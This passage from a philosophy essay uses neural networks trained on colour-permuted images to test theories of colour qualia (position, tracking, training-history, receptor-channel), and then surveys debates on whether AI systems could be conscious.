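Besides the tracking and position theories, we can use the case to test a *receptor-channel view*, which ties quality to the input line that carries the signal. On this view, a strong signal in the first channel produces the reddish quality, whatever caused the signal and whatever the network does with it. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller held a similar view about the senses. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see light, and Müller explained this by saying that the optic nerve produces visual sensations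 however it is stimulated.

The table gives the verdicts for a tomato in each case. "Training history" is Dretske's theory with training in place of evolution. The last three rows are for the original network after a change of surroundings, once enough time has passed for its new camera to count as usual.

| Network and tomato | Input and state | Bare pattern | Covariation | Training history | Receptor channel |
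|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, red tomato | *x*, *r* | reddish | reddish | reddish | reddish |
| Trained from scratch with a crossed camera, red tomato | *P x*, *r* | reddish | reddish | reddish | bluish |
| Trained from scratch in a recoloured world, blue tomato | *P x*, *r* | reddish | bluish | bluish | bluish |
| Trained from scratch on Inverted Earth, blue tomato | *x*, *r* | reddish | bluish | bluish | reddish |
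| Moved to Inverted Earth, blue tomato | *x*, *r* | reddish | bluish | reddish | reddish |
| Crossed camera and front repair, red tomato | *P x*, *r* | reddish | reddish | reddish | bluish |
| Crossed camera and back repair, red tomato | *P x*, *b* | bluish | reddish | disputed | bluish |

### Crossed wires from the start

A programmer who trains a network on ordinary photographs with permuted colour channels has made a sensor swap, because the photographed tomatoes were red. Red things produce *r* in this network, as in the original, and *r* has the same place among the other states, so tracking theories and position theories agree that the quality of *r* is reddish. Knowing for certain that the network had this quality wouldn't help us choose between the theories.

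The permuted network would count against the receptor-channel view. On that view, the red tomato gives this network a bluish quality because the signal arrives on the third line. But training adjusts the first layer to the order of the lines, so from there onward nothing in the network corresponds to the supposed difference in quality. A defender could insist that quality belongs to the input lines themselves, but would then have to explain why it matters to the network which line is which when no later activation depends on it.

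No philosopher seems to have published this comparison for networks. The closest case is a spatial one in Chalmers's *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, which imagines a newborn with devices that reverse left and right in everything she senses and in her movements. Chalmers judges that she would not grow up under a lifelong illusion. If she would, we might be under one too, because evolution could have produced a similar rewiring in our ancestors (the image on the retina is already upside down). We couldn't easily rule this out, so we wouldn't know which side was our left.

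The argument applies quite well to colour channels, but it is about content. Chalmers thinks that a tree on the child's right might give her the experience we have of a tree on our left, and that her experience would still be accurate. So he allows for an experience with an inverted quality and a correct content. Such an experience is less plausible in the network trained with a crossed camera, because a red tomato puts that network back in the state *r*.

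### Identical networks, different tomatoes

A network trained in the recoloured world has the state *r* when it faces a blue tomato. Position theories imply that the state's quality is reddish, because the pattern alone determines it, while tracking theories imply that it is bluish, because the outside colour determines it.

Suppose the programmer trains one network on the ordinary town seen through a crossed camera, and another on the recoloured town seen through an ordinary camera. Both setups produce the same picture files. She uses the same starting weights and shows the pictures in the same order, so the finished networks have identical weights. She then shows both networks the same red tomato through crossed cameras, and all their activations match. Yet on the training-history theory, *r* has the function of indicating red in the first network and blue in the second, so the first has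 a reddish quality and the second a bluish one.

Philosophers have long imagined perfect duplicates in different surroundings, and a programmer could actually build this pair. A tracking theorist can answer that identical things often differ in meaning because of their history, as the printed word "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German. That is a good answer about content, but applying it to quality requires the further assumption that quality follows content, which Block denies.

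The programmer can make the case harder for someone who thinks quality depends on training history by mixing the sources of the training pictures. Suppose 30% of them come from the recoloured town and the rest from the ordinary one. She can raise that share to 50% or 90% without changing a number in any file, so every version of the training produces the same network. On the training-history view, quality should be reddish at 0% and bluish at 100%, but there is no plausible account of what it should be in between. The same problem arises for the traveller's fifty years on Inverted Earth, and Chalmers also raises it against theories on which the surroundings fix quality. The network's case involves no change over time, and the network's own states are as definite at 50% as at 0%.

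A storage system that found two identical weight files might delete one to save space. The training-history theory implies that it would matter which file the system kept, even though every later computation would be the same.

These results don't refute the theory that quality depends on history. Someone who already holds it can accept them, just as Dretske accepted that Swampman has no experiences. But a bare-pattern theorist avoids them all, since she needs to know only what is inside the machine.

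### When the original network moves

Moving the original network to Inverted Earth separates the two tracking theories. The network was trained on red tomatoes, so the training-history theory implies SAME. The covariation theory implies DIFFERENT once blue things become the usual cause of the network's state *r*. A network trained from scratch on Inverted Earth doesn't separate the theories, because it was trained on blue tomatoes and they also cause its state *r* now.

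Covariation implies, strangely, that the quality of a network's response to the same pixel would change at some point on Inverted Earth, even if its weights stay fixed after training and no picture leaves a lasting change in it. The traveller's brain, by contrast, at least ages during her fifty years away. The result also depends on whether we count causes across all running copies of a network or for each one. If a thousand copies run on Earth and one runs on Inverted Earth, the usual cause of *r* might be red for the weight file but blue for the single copy. A covariation theorist would presumably consider each running copy separately.

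A defender of the training-history theory has to specify what training gave *r* the function of indicating. For Dretske, natural selection preserved our ancestors' colour states because they carried information about colours. Training preserves weights because they help the network produce the right label, which was "tomato", so perhaps *r* has the function of indicating tomatoes rather than any colour. This is less of a problem if the network uses the same state for many categories, because red is then what tomatoes, fire engines and strawberries have in common.

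The fine-tuned network again raises the question of which training counts. After a back repair, a red tomato produces *b*, which the last layer has learned to classify as a tomato. The original training gave *b* the function of indicating blue, but fine-tuning trained the last layer to use it to recognise red things. The quality is bluish if only the original training counts, and reddish, as on the covariation theory, if later training can replace the old function.

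The repaired network is closer to Bain's Len than the network trained from scratch is. Bain assumed that a red cube puts Len in the brain state that green things produce in other people. Training from scratch removes such a mismatch, but a back repair preserves it and still gets the labels right. Bain's question about who is making a mistake therefore applies to the repaired network. Both it and the original network identify red tomatoes correctly, which is a reason to give their states the same content. A bare-pattern theorist can agree and still hold that the qualities differ, because *b* is close to the states for purple and sky blue, and *r* isn't.

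### Two readings of position

A position theorist who ties positions to outside stimuli reaches the verdicts in the covariation column, provided that the crossed camera counts as part of normal vision. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014) extend this reading to smells in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*. The same reading gives *r* the place of blue in the recoloured world, because *r* distinguishes blue things from others there.

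However, this place is not exactly like the place of blue in the original network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original can distinguish 12 steps between red and orange but only 7 between blue and sky blue. Exchanging red and blue turns orange into a sky blue, so the network trained in the recoloured world can distinguish 12 steps between blue and sky blue and 7 between red and orange. If a quality depends on how many steps separate it from its neighbours, the second network's quality for blue differs from the original's, and "bluish" in the table is only an approximation.

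The bare-pattern reading also has to choose between two versions of the idea that colour experience involves similarities, a choice that the permutation hides. Fleming and Shea (2024) distinguish the two in *Quality space computations for consciousness*. In the modest version, we experience similarities only between colours that are in view together. In the stronger "whole-structure" version, the quality of a single colour depends on the entire map of possible colours, even distant parts of it. They compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, whose place depends on everything else on the map. On this version, a lone flash of light would look no particular colour to a creature that could never see anything else.

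The verdicts in the bare-pattern column require the whole-structure version, because a picture might contain only red. This causes no difficulty for two networks whose maps match exactly. But two ordinary networks with different random starts have slightly different maps, so a strict whole-structure theorist must conclude that red tomatoes give them slightly different qualities. That may be acceptable, since people also differ in which colours they can tell apart. But whether two networks have "the same quality" then depends on how closely their maps agree, and nobody has said how closely they must agree.

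### Where does the network begin?

In all these verdicts, the camera is separate from the network, and the network tracks the tomato. But a network that learned from picture files never had a camera of its own, so perhaps the files are its surroundings and it tracks pixel values.

That would change the verdict on the most common case, the network trained with a crossed camera. In this network, *r* responds to pixels with a high third number, whereas in the original it responds to pixels with a high first number. A tracking theorist who says that *r* tracks pixel numbers would conclude that the qualities differ, and would agree with the receptor-channel view in every row of the table. To agree with the position theorist about the crossed camera, the tracking theorist has to say that *r* tracks the tomato instead. Tracking theorists normally say this about humans, because we see tomatoes and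 not the signals in our own eyes. It is harder to justify for a network that only sorts files.

The position theorist also has to say which layers count, because distances between pixel values can't distinguish red from blue. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), is 255 units from yellow, magenta and black, and about 361 from green, blue and white. Pure blue has the same set of distances, with cyan in place of yellow. Training on photographs can make the pattern of distances in later layers asymmetric, because some colours are more common in the world than others, and red can have a unique position only in those layers.

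Some theories of consciousness specify which parts of a system contribute to the quality of its experience. Giulio Tononi proposed in *An information integration theory of consciousness* that this quality depends on the causal relations among the elements of a "complex", a group of elements that integrate information with one another. These relations define an abstract "qualia space", and relations outside the complex don't contribute to it. If a camera and its wires lay outside the complex, crossing the wires would affect quality only by affecting what happened inside. This theory also makes quality depend on inner relations, but they are relations between the network's parts rather than distances between its states. Its supporters have also argued that ordinary digital computers are unlikely to be conscious, whatever program they run.

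### Similar to the network, or similar for its task?

A position theorist also has to show that the distances between activations are related to how colours look. A classifier learns to sort pictures by label, so its late layers tend to give similar activations to pictures that share one. Training may therefore bring red and green apples closer together if both are labelled "apple", and move tomatoes and red peppers apart if their labels differ. VGG16 relied on yellow for school buses but hardly used colour for minivans, so the importance of colour depends on the category even within one network.

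Testing the network with plain coloured chips removes the shapes of apples and peppers but not the effects of training. The distances also vary from layer to layer. After a back repair, the final scores group a red tomato with other tomatoes, so the bare-pattern verdict in the last row is correct only for the middle layers.

Researchers face the same problem with the brain, but they can check brain activity against people's judgements of similarity. According to Fleming and Shea, researchers can work out which colour a person is looking at from activity in either V1, an early region of the visual cortex, or V4, but the distances between activity patterns match those judgements only in V4. This suggests that V4, not V1, is part of the basis of colour experience. A classifier makes no similarity judgements, so researchers cannot tell which layer's map matters. A vision-language model can answer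 questions about colour similarity, but its answers may reflect what people usually write about colours.

Fleming and Shea add that this method works whether or not similarities make a quality what it is. So finding that two networks have perfectly matching maps would not show that position theory is true.

### Does the network have any qualities?

The largest objection is that there may be nothing it is like to be a vision network, in which case every entry in the table describes a quality that doesn't exist. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* contrasts two positions. Computational functionalists hold that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires a living body or brain, which no network on a computer has.

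A simple classifier is a poor candidate for consciousness even if computational functionalism is true, because it processes each picture in a single pass, keeps no memory of the last one, and pursues no goals. Each theory's verdict is therefore best read as conditional, describing what colour qualities a system wired like this one would have if it had any. The verdicts are still useful because theories of quality are meant to cover every perceiver that has qualities, and a future machine might be conscious and have a learned first layer.

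It would be rash to drop the condition, given how widely opinions about more capable systems vary. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of organisation they treat as decisive: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. In their model, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which level one favours and how one reads the evidence. They offer these figures to show how much depends on the assumptions, not as an estimate.

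Their levels also help locate the disagreement about the recoloured world. The two networks with identical weights behave the same way given the same inputs, perform the same computations, and could run on the same kind of chip. If they differ at all, they differ in their relation to the environment, so the choice of level affects which colour qualities a system could have as well as whether it has any.

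Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues that attempts to apply existing theories of consciousness to AI have settled very little. Most of these theories were made for the human brain, so researchers have to make contested choices to adapt them to machines. Hoel instead looks for systems to which hardly any of them could apply. A prime example is a lookup table, which goes from each input to a stored output in one step.

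A lookup table could in principle copy our classifier. It would need an entry for every possible picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so the number of entries would have more than 360,000 digits. Permuting the channels would only rearrange the entries. The table would give every tomato the right label, but it would have no layers in which tomatoes were nearer to oranges than to limes, so a bare-pattern theorist has a clear reason to deny that it has colour qualities. Someone who defined position purely by which stimuli a system can distinguish would need another reason, because the table distinguishes all the stimuli that the network distinguishes.

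Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues use a different method, described in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). Researchers derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and use them to decide how confident to be that a particular system is conscious. One of the group's indicators, "sparse and smooth" coding, directly concerns quality spaces. In this kind of coding, each input activates relatively few units and similar inputs produce similar activations.

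The group took this indicator from perceptual reality monitoring theory. On that theory, a perceptual state becomes conscious when a separate mechanism classifies it as reflecting the outside world rather than imagination or noise. The theory uses the quality space to explain what the experience is like, but doesn't treat it as enough to make a state conscious. Butlin, Long and colleagues note that AI systems can meet the condition quite easily, since deep networks already have smooth codes and standard training techniques can make them sparse. A classifier could therefore have the right kind of quality space without the monitoring mechanism. Permuting the channels and retraining would leave the code just as sparse and smooth, so an ordinary network and its permuted counterpart would meet the indicator equally well, and it doesn't bear on which quality either would have.
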